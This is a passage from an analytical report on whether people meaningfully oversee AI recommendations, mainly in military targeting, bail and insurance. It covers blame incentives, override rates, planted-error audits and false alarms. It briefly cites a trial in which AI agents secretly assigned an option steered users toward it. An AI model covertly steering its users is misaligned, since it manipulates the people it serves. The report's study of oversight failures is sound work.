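If the system needs consent, units carry out none of those 20 strikes. The wrong strike doesn't happen, and 19 valid targets wait or escape. If the system proceeds by default after a six-minute veto window, units carry out all 20 strikes, including the wrong one, even though the officers did the same thing.

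Baum and Laux's gate and switch differ most when the human is absent, overloaded or cut off. Neither is always safer. If no one responds at a gate, a real missile can get through, which is why Patriot has an automatic mode. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the delay from a gate usually does much less harm.

The two designs also leave different evidence. A signature at a gate shows at least that the officer was at the desk. A switch leaves the same record whether the officer studied the case and agreed or was out of the room. It also makes refusal more conspicuous than approval, because the officer must act to refuse but can approve by doing nothing.

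### The personal cost of saying no

An officer may approve a doubtful recommendation because refusing it is riskier for the officer. Amoroso and colleagues take this argument from a 2014 essay by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An operator who overrides the system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", while one who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame the AI. Amoroso and colleagues add that subordinates may copy superiors who are lenient towards the machine's advice.

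In an invented example, an officer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a supposed launcher is a tanker. Refusing to strike a real launcher would bring the officer 10 units of blame, and every refusal requires a written explanation that takes 1 unit of effort. Striking a tanker would bring 40 units of blame, but the officer may be able to shift three-quarters of it onto the software and the people behind it.

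| Choice | Expected cost if the officer bears all the blame | Expected cost if the officer bears a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0.7 × 10 + 1 = 8 | 0.7 × 10 + 1 = 8 |
| Approve | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

An officer who cares only about these costs refuses in the first case and approves in the second, with the same doubts about the target. In general, such an officer refuses when the chance of error is higher than

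(*R* + *w*) / (*R* + *B*)

where *R* is the blame for refusing a valid target, *w* is the cost of the written explanation and *B* is the officer's own share of the blame for a wrong strike. The threshold is 22 percent if the officer bears all the blame and 55 percent if the officer bears a quarter. If a wrong strike really is four times as bad as a missed launcher, the officer ought to refuse above 20 percent.

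Strictly speaking, the officer with the 55 percent threshold is making a substantive decision rather than ratifying, because this officer would still refuse a bad enough case. But the officer's incentives distort the decision, so the officer would approve many strikes that a disinterested one would stop.

The example leaves out conscience, which matters a great deal to many officers. The person who signed can also get most of the blame, especially after a public scandal. But approval could look even safer, because people may discover a wrong refusal the same day, if the launcher fires, but may never discover a wrong strike if nobody visits the site.

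### The counter-drone memorandum

Written rules can also make refusal more burdensome than approval. On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of counter-drone equipment at military bases and other sites in the United States. It requires officials who review requests to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to an official release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials who deny a request must submit written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

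The memorandum governs the authorisation of equipment and its use, including radio frequencies, network permissions, and safety and legal reviews. It does not govern AI recommendations. According to the release, it leaves the existing rules on operational counter-drone use unchanged, so it does not set rules for when to shoot.

Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, but the paperwork requirements are less balanced. A denial needs a signed explanation, while an official can grant interim approval before the longer-term documentation is complete if tests point to low or manageable risk. The published accounts mention no matching explanation for approvals, although the required reviews presumably produce some record.

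The new burden on officials may correct an old bias towards delay, since an official who leaves a frequency request unanswered for months may face no consequences if a drone then gets through. A written rationale also gives others something to check. But an official with a real safety concern now has to defend it to a task force whose job is to remove barriers.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The reported corrections leave that requirement in place. They remove references to a deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

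Under the memorandum, if an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the request is neither approved nor denied, and the requester notifies the Secretary's office. A targeting cell could use the same procedure with a much shorter deadline.

### Targets at naviHealth

A civilian case shows how an employer can discourage staff from departing from an algorithm without forbidding them to. NaviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care for patients after they leave hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay in a nursing home. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing the performance goals for case managers who used it. In 2022 the goal was to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's projection. In 2023 NaviHealth narrowed the margin to less than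 1 percent.

The goal applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One manager had 27 patients on the list. If the algorithm had projected 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and a 1 percent margin would have allowed fewer than five extra days for all 27. A single patient who needed another week would have put the manager over the target unless others left early, so the manager could argue for a longer stay in any one case, but not often.

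Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. Another former case manager said that after UnitedHealth took over, staff had to make the prediction come true "or there's consequences".

The company said it did not use the tool or the targets to deny care. It told Ross and Herman that the 1 percent figure was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not use it in isolation to judge an employee or apply it to an individual patient. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, apparently the same staff, may approve further care, but only a physician may deny it. On this account, the staff had full formal authority to depart from the algorithm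 in the patient's favour, but the former employees said that most of their requests for longer stays failed.

The documents are good evidence that the targets existed. The evidence that naviHealth punished people for departing from the algorithm is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees and Lynch had also missed other goals. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by patients and their families goes further and alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated. Disciplinary records might show whether it did, but UnitedHealth has opposed handing them over, calling the request irrelevant and burdensome. The case was still in progress in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

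A target can influence staff even if the company never fires anyone for missing it, because expecting consequences is enough. The reported pressure for output in Gaza would work the same way. In both settings, an investigator who read only the rules on who may approve what would not see this pressure.

### What Petrov's refusal can prove

Stanislav Petrov rejected a machine's warning with little to protect him if he did so. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later told interviewers that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the false alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping up his log during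 the alarm.

Petrov had a telephone, a few minutes and the job of assessing the warning. He refused to confirm an attack, which left the final decision to others. If he was wrong, ground radar would probably have picked up the missiles soon afterwards, and Soviet leaders could still have decided what to do, though with less time.

The case shows that a person can overrule a machine's warning under great pressure if he has reasons of his own, but it is poor evidence about the Soviet system. If only two in ten duty officers would have done the same, the country had a bad safeguard and was lucky in who was on duty that night.

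One refusal cannot prove that Petrov could tell false alarms from real ones. An officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same call, and a refusal made regardless of the merits involves no more judgment than a ratification. Petrov's stated reasons suggest that he was not such an officer, but he gave them after he knew he was right. The story is also famous because he was right. If he had dismissed a real attack, people would cite him as an argument for automation.

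### The duty to refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as part of customary law. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime cannot rely on superior orders if the order was manifestly unlawful. After Israeli border police killed civilians at Kafr Qasim in 1956, an Israeli military court compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it.

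A wrong nomination is an error of fact, so it isn't manifestly unlawful in the way an order to shoot prisoners is. A missile launcher is a lawful target, and a tanker labelled "missile launcher" looks like one on the screen. An officer with a 30 percent doubt can't call the strike manifestly unlawful, and if the commander has ordered the cell to keep the queue moving, disobeying because of that doubt could bring punishment. Without such an order, the officer has only a recommendation, and the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders hardly applies.

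The duty to take precautions gives an officer who doubts that a target is military a legal argument for more time. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. But what is feasible depends partly on the circumstances, which may include the pace set by superiors, and the Protocol does not protect the career of an officer who asks for a delay.

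### Making refusal easier

The invented example can give a rough idea of what different remedies would do. In each row of the table, the officer still expects to bear only a quarter of the blame for a wrong strike.

| Arrangement | Chance of error above which the officer refuses or holds |
| --- | --- |
| Written reasons for refusals only | 55% |
| Written reasons for refusals and approvals | 50% |
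| A holding option that cuts the blame for stopping a valid target from 10 to 4 | 36% |
| Protected dissent that cuts the same blame from 10 to 2 | 25% |
| Protected dissent, with written reasons for both | 17% |

Requiring officers to justify approvals as fully as refusals does little here because paperwork was never the main deterrent to refusing. It might do more where explanations are long or go to a hostile reader. Written reasons for approval would also give investigators better evidence than a signature, at least until officers began reusing the same sentence or letting the software write it.

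A holding option, such as watching the vehicle for another hour, is more useful because the officer can choose it without being sure, and new evidence may arrive in the meantime. It suits fixed targets best, and frequent use would build up a backlog. The cell must also decide what happens when the hour runs out. If the strike then goes ahead by default, the officer has only gained more time to veto it.

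Escalation lets a junior officer pass a doubt, and some of the blame, to someone with more authority. It works badly if the senior officer reviews only refusals, since everyone then learns that approvals attract no attention. The cell could correct this by also sending the senior officer a random sample of approvals.

Protected dissent has the largest effect in the example, but it is the hardest remedy to put in place. A rule can forbid punishment for an honest refusal, but a superior can still write a lukewarm appraisal or assign the officer to a worse post. A headquarters would also have to stop rewarding approvals or agreement with the software, since a target like naviHealth's would undo the rule. The protection must cover refusals that turn out to be wrong, because an officer cannot know in advance which refusals will be wrong.

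Protecting officers who refuse can also go too far. At a threshold of 17 percent, the officer refuses some strikes that should go ahead under the example's 20 percent standard, and an officer who faced no consequences for refusing might reject everything. Commanders could limit the protection to refusals for which the officer gave a reason at the time, and judge the reason by what the officer could have known then.

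## What do override rates show?

A headquarters that protects officers who refuse nominations will want to know whether they refuse the right ones. The easiest figure to check is the override rate, the share of machine recommendations that approvers reject or change. Anyone with the approval log can calculate it, but the rate alone does not show how many errors the officers caught.

### Four outcomes behind one rate

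In the invented cell, a group of officers that rejects exactly the 24 wrong nominations has the same 5 percent override rate as a group that rejects 24 at random. The table sorts each group's answers into the four possible outcomes, using rounded averages for the random group.

| Outcome | First group | Random group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice rejected | 24 | 1 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0 | 23 |
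| Right advice rejected | 0 | 23 |
| Right advice accepted | 456 | 433 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that approvers reject, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. The first group has a detection rate of 100 percent and a false-rejection rate of zero. The random group has about 5 percent for both, because its choices don't depend on whether a recommendation is right.

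If *e* is the software's error rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-rejection rate, then

override rate = *e* × *D* + (1 - *e*) × *F*

Even an investigator who knows that *e* is 5 percent can't calculate *D* and *F* from an override rate of 5 percent. Both groups in the table have that rate, and so would a third group that rejected 24 valid nominations and no wrong ones.

Recent definitions of oversight are based on results instead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) looks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The random group's overrides would do badly by both definitions, since on average they stop 19 valid strikes for every wrong one.

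### Skill and willingness to refuse

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgments based on imperfect evidence. It lets them distinguish between how well people can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they give one of the two answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI.

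In the standard model, each nomination looks more or less suspicious to the officer. Wrong nominations look more suspicious on average, but there is some overlap, because some tankers look just like launchers. The officer rejects every nomination that looks more suspicious than some cutoff. The usual measure of discrimination is

*d′* = *z*(*D*) - *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The random group has a *d′* of 0 because its two rates are equal. The table shows officers with a *d′* of 2, which is fairly good, at three different cutoffs.

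| Willingness to refuse | Wrong nominations rejected, out of 24 | Valid nominations rejected, out of 456 | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9 | 5 | 3% |
| Medium | 15 | 23 | 8% |
| High | 21 | 91 | 23% |

The officers are equally skilled in all three rows. They would move towards the first row if refusing brought blame and paperwork, and towards the third if their dissent were protected. Clearer imagery, more time or a warning about overhead images could raise *d′* itself. A commander who sees the override rate rise from 3 to 8 percent can't tell whether the officers have become better at finding errors or just more willing to refuse.

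### What the rate ought to be

A perfect approver's override rate equals the software's error rate. A real approver's override rate also depends on the approver's own mistakes. For example, officers might catch 80 percent of the software's errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of its valid nominations, however good the software is.

| Software's error rate | Override rate | Share of rejections that stop a wrong strike |
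| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 28% | 87% |
| 5% | 9% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

With the best software, 10,000 nominations would include 10 errors. The officers would catch eight of them but also stop about 500 valid strikes. Even if a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed launcher, as in the earlier example about blame, these officers would do more harm than good by refusing so often. As the software improves, they should demand stronger evidence before refusing, so their override rate should fall.

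An override rate near zero can reflect excellent software, but it can also mean that the officers aren't checking the nominations or that someone removed the bad ones earlier. If analysts took out 22 of 24 wrong nominations before they reached the cell, officers who caught the remaining two would have an override rate of only 0.4 percent. Officers who signed everything would have a rate of zero, so one shift's log would hardly distinguish the two groups.

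An override rate of zero is much more informative when an investigator has an independent estimate of the error rate. If 24 nominations in a shift are wrong, officers who catch half of all errors would miss all 24 less than once in ten million shifts, while officers who catch only a tenth would do so in about 8 percent of shifts. A rate of zero would therefore be strong evidence that the officers either did not check the nominations or had no useful information to check them against. This calculation assumes that they catch or miss each error independently, which would be wrong if all 24 errors came from one faulty database that the officers also relied on.

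### Judges who overrode a risk score

The best field evidence comes from bail decisions in the United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

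Lenient judges will override many recommendations to detain, even if they agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. This comparison separates skill from willingness to release, much as signal detection theory does.

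Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. They also estimated that 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the peer-reviewed version in the Review of Economic Studies.

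Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a judge's override rate did not predict performance. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second, so the differences in performance were not just luck. The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

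These overrides suggest that the judges were not simply ratifying the algorithm's advice. Their own assessments changed many outcomes, although most of the judges would have done better by following the advice. A high override rate can therefore be evidence that people are making their own decisions, without showing whether those decisions are good.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found that hiring managers with high override rates hired worse staff, and that most departures from guidelines for a heart condition had no measurable justification. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

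Bail is also easier to score than targeting. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues had one standard to apply. They got similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. In targeting, an officer might refuse to strike a correctly labelled launcher because the bomb would destroy a village's grain, and a score based only on labels would count the refusal as a false rejection.

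A recommendation can change what people do without giving them new evidence. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), discussing this research in *Who decides?*, stresses that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because following a recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame. A low override rate may partly reflect that protection.

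### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail data are missing some outcomes, a problem that also affects targeting. No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, so outcomes are known only for the people judges released. Angelova and colleagues calculated that, under the most extreme assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

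Angelova and colleagues got a much narrower estimate because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so the people they released closely resembled the whole group. Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent among the people actually released, so the judges were apparently detaining many of the wrong people.

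In the invented cell, the officers in the "medium" row reject 38 nominations and approve 442. Investigators later check every strike and find that nine were wrong, but nobody checks the rejected nominations. If all 38 were wrong, the officers caught 38 of 47 errors, or 81 percent, and if none were, they caught no errors. In fact 15 were wrong, so the officers caught 15 of 24 errors, or 63 percent, but the investigators can establish only that the figure is between 0 and 81 percent.

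Random assignment could help here too. If the software distributed nominations among officers at random, the strikes approved by an officer who signed everything would give the best estimate of the software's error rate, provided someone established the truth about each strike. But a cell with four approvers offers much less variation than a court with 62 judges. Drones could also keep watching a random sample of rejected vehicles, though commanders will often have more urgent uses for the drones.

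### The surveillance court's two counts

An override rate also depends on when the counting starts. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews government requests for intelligence surveillance. In 2025 it approved surveillance in all 250 final applications that requested electronic surveillance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). It modified the proposed orders in eight of them, or about 3 percent.

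But the government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider it. The government may change or withdraw the proposal after the court raises concerns, and a count of final applications doesn't show those changes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* counts the proposals. In 2025 there were 257 for electronic surveillance, physical search or both. The court granted 157 of the proposed orders, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The other 82 were counted as modified. About 39 percent did not go through as first proposed.

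The contrast is even greater for business records, though the numbers are small. The Justice Department counts three final applications in 2025, none modified, while the courts' office counts three proposals, all modified.

The higher figures are evidence that the court's review affects many applications, an effect the 3 percent figure would not reflect. They don't show whether the changes were improvements or how large they were. A modification might remove a person from the surveillance or merely correct a date.

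In a targeting cell, an officer's doubt could stop a strike without being logged as an override. For example, an officer might phone an analyst about a blurred image, and the analyst might withdraw the nomination before the officer has to decide on it. A cell whose officers and analysts work well together could have a very low override rate for this reason.

### The missing military figures

Published accounts of AI in targeting contain much more about speed than about rejections. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using open sources to detect loss of control over AI, repeats the account of 20-second approvals but gives no rejection rate, and neither do the accounts of Gospel, Lavender, Maven and Avengers discussed earlier. The armed forces concerned may well keep such figures internally. If the disputed 10 percent error rate for Lavender is accurate, a rejection rate near zero would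 be alarming, but the actual rate is not publicly known.

Even a published override rate would be hard to interpret, because armed forces often learn late or never what a target really was. The deaths of many children in Minab led journalists and the United Nations to investigate, but a water tanker destroyed on an empty road may attract no attention. The wreckage may also lie in enemy territory, and a strike can destroy the evidence that would identify the target. Commanders have even less reason to investigate a target they decided not to hit.

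Publishing the rate could also turn it into a quota. If commanders decided that a healthy cell rejects 5 percent of nominations, officers could satisfy them by rejecting every twentieth one. If commanders preferred a low rate, the figure would work like naviHealth's target and discourage officers from departing from the software.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before re-election votes, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. These judges had no quota, but the result indirectly suggests that outside pressure can change an override rate without making decisions more accurate.

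### What to record

A useful record would let an investigator reconstruct how the officer's view related to the machine's output. The table shows an invented entry for one nomination.

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judgment | "Cannot tell", entered before the label appeared | Whether the label changed the officer's mind |
| Change made | Held the strike for an hour, then refused it | Whether the officer changed the substance or only a detail |
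| Reason | "Hose at the rear, no missile tube" | Whether the officer used evidence about this vehicle |
| Time | Opened the case at 02:10, held it at 02:19 | Whether the officer had time to make the checks described |
| Machine confidence | 0.91 | Whether officers refuse more often when the software is less sure |
| Later outcome | A drone saw the vehicle delivering water the next day | Whether the refusal was right |

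The record has to cover approvals as well as refusals, because every error that officers miss is among the approvals. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend that people record an independent judgment first and give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and that auditors check a sample of the agreements. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, wants auditors to examine rejection and correction rates alongside reasons and review times, and warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. Neither work tests its proposals on military approvers.

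If officers reject 5 percent of nominations with a machine confidence score of 0.99 and also 5 percent of those with a score of 0.60, either the score is a poor guide to error or the officers are not picking out the doubtful cases. Later outcomes could show which. The record should also note the software version, since an update can change both the scores and the error rate.

Writing all this down, at one minute per nomination, would take the four officers eight of their combined 48 working hours in each shift. The cell could instead keep the full record for one nomination in ten, which would take 48 minutes. The software would have to select the sample at random before an officer opened the case, because nobody can record a first judgment after seeing the label.

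A sample of 48 would contain only two or three wrong nominations on average. The cell would need about three weeks of round-the-clock shifts to collect 100 wrong ones, and it would still have to identify them. Examiners can plant errors instead, so that they already know which nominations are wrong.

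## Can approvers be tested with planted errors?

An examiner who plants a wrong nomination in the queue knows that the approver should refuse it. Planting errors is the most direct of the six tests because the examiner can change the case and see whether the approver's answer changes.

### An audit of the invented cell

The examiner first chooses errors that the software and its databases really make. In the invented cell, these could be tankers labelled as launchers, buildings that have changed use since the last record, and nominations that leave out the family living next door. Missing information may be the hardest error to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. Officers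 might do better or worse than software at noticing omissions, but an audit that plants only wrong labels can't test this.

The examiner then builds cases with known answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes testing an AI's judgment in chemistry with a verified case and a copy in which exactly one fact is wrong. In the cell, both versions of a nomination would show the label "missile launcher", a score of 0.91 and the same bomb, but the raw video would show a missile tube in the sound version and a water hose in the altered one. Different officers would see the two versions. If they approve 95 percent of both, they are ratifying the label. If they approve 95 percent of the sound versions and 30 percent of the altered ones, the video is changing their answers. The sound versions also measure the false-rejection rate, so an officer can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

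Officers can know that the cell runs such tests, but not when, because people who expect an error probably look harder for it. ChatGPT showed a similar pattern in Lavinda's small pilot. It noticed three of five altered facts when it received a routine request, and the other two only after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

Before inserting anything, the examiner makes sure no unit can act on a planted nomination. The system then records the officer's answer and reason, the time taken and the images opened. Soon afterwards the examiner tells the officer that the case was a test and shows what was wrong with it. Four planted errors and four sound cases per shift would take 48 minutes of the cell's 48 working hours, and after five shifts the examiner would have 20 planted errors to analyse.

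### What 20 planted errors can establish

Suppose the officers catch 14 of the 20. Their measured detection rate is 70 percent, but they might have caught 12 or 16 with slightly different luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

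(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 - *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the cell catches 14 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent, so the commander can't tell whether it misses half of all errors or only one in seven. Narrowing the range to about ten points either side would take about 80 planted errors, or ten days of round-the-clock shifts.

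The results for each officer are much less certain. An officer who catches three of five planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 23 to 88 percent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* reaches a similar conclusion about airport screeners, and recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough and accounting for each image's difficulty.

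A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If officers catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 10 percent, since officers with that rate would catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a rough upper limit on the miss rate. With 24 wrong nominations per shift, a 10 percent miss rate would mean two or three wrong strikes.

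Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose officers review a batch of old nominations and catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 percent, along with 12 real ones. If real and planted errors are equally easy to find, the batch contained about 12 / 0.7, or 17, real errors, and the officers missed about five. Using the ends of the Wilson interval instead of 70 percent gives a range of 14 to 25 real errors in the batch.

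The assumption that real and planted errors are equally hard to find matters even more than the sample size. If the officers find real errors only half as often as planted ones, the batch contained about 34 real errors. The mix of planted errors also matters. If the 14 they caught were all mislabelled tankers and the six they missed were all outdated building records, the 70 percent catch rate would not predict how many they would catch in a different mix.

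### False threats in airport X-rays

The closest precedent in use is threat image projection, which many countries require in baggage screening. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), screeners who report the threat learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that US clinical laboratories face a comparable test. They must process test samples, whose known results are not disclosed to them, alongside real patients' samples.

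Screeners may learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A high score would then partly measure skill at spotting edited pictures. An officer in the cell might likewise notice that planted nominations always arrive on the hour or never come with intercepts.

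Screeners need the practice because people often miss things they rarely see (the rare-target effect). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target, but does not consistently change how well they can tell targets from other things. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies may have exaggerated the size of the effect, but its direction was very consistent.

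In most of these experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images, which is close to the 5 percent of the cell's nominations that are wrong. Approvers have a somewhat different task, since they check a label instead of searching a picture for something hidden. But if rarity affects them in the same way, they will refuse too seldom even when they are able to see the problem.

### Why the test changes the result

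Planting targets can partly counteract this. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 percent of the 250 ordinary images. Mixing in 50 extra images, each containing a T and followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68 to 76 percent. The planted targets seem to work by making targets appear more common, not through feedback alone.

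Such an audit therefore improves the attention it is measuring. If the cell's officers catch 70 percent of errors during a month-long audit, they may catch fewer once the examiner leaves. A commander could avoid this problem by planting errors permanently, which would make the audit a safeguard as well as a test. Four planted errors per shift might be too few, though, since one image in six was a planted target in the first experiment.

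The benefit also depends on what the examiner plants. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two targets, students got no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling whichever target appeared more often in the planted images, which may explain the result. Officers repeatedly tested with planted tankers may become very good at finding tankers without paying any more attention to a school in an outdated record.

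Feedback needs some care for the same reason. Caruso and colleagues found a larger rare-target effect when people learned the right answer after every image, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Feedback on planted errors alone reminds officers that errors occur, but an examiner who also confirms every valid nomination may teach them that refusing is hardly ever right.

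Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and false alarms rose too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. A headquarters that wants fewer wrong strikes might therefore gain as much from having a second officer examine the case afresh, although planted errors would still measure how well approvers detect errors.

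### Tests of people who review AI output

The experiments on explanations described earlier already gave people AI answers that the researchers knew were wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied human judges with access to an AI that was usually right. In one of its two studies, some judges first had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that helping such judges is not straightforward. The cell could likewise have officers read a case for "launcher" and a case for "tanker", and use planted errors to test whether this helps.

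*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. AI companies do plant flaws in real work to test their monitoring software, but according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind it. The paper suggests that companies insert flawed AI proposals for decisions reserved to humans, such as whether to start a large training run, and report the share that people override. A targeting cell could use almost the same test.

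*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86 percent of the time. It is hard to tell how much of this was ratification without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option unaided.

### When a test looks real

On 9 November 1979, simulated data for a Soviet missile attack entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone of 250 missiles, then in a second call of 2,200. According to Robert Gates, who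 later became Secretary of Defense, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

According to the U.S. Space Force, the test should have run on an off-line backup system. NORAD officials had previously asked for an isolated test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by congressional auditors, records that NORAD got a separate test facility for $16 million after the false alarm. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. When nobody knows how test data escaped, moving the tests to different computers is a much better remedy than asking operators to be more careful.

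Two further false alarms in June 1980 came from test messages. NORAD had been checking its communication lines with messages in the format of a missile warning, usually with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty component replaced zeros with other digits. GAO reports that NORAD then switched to test messages in a different format. The cell can't make its tests visibly different, because a planted nomination has to look real to the officer. But the nomination can carry a hidden marker that stops the software from releasing a strike, and an examiner outside the cell can hold each approval while comparing it with the list of tests.

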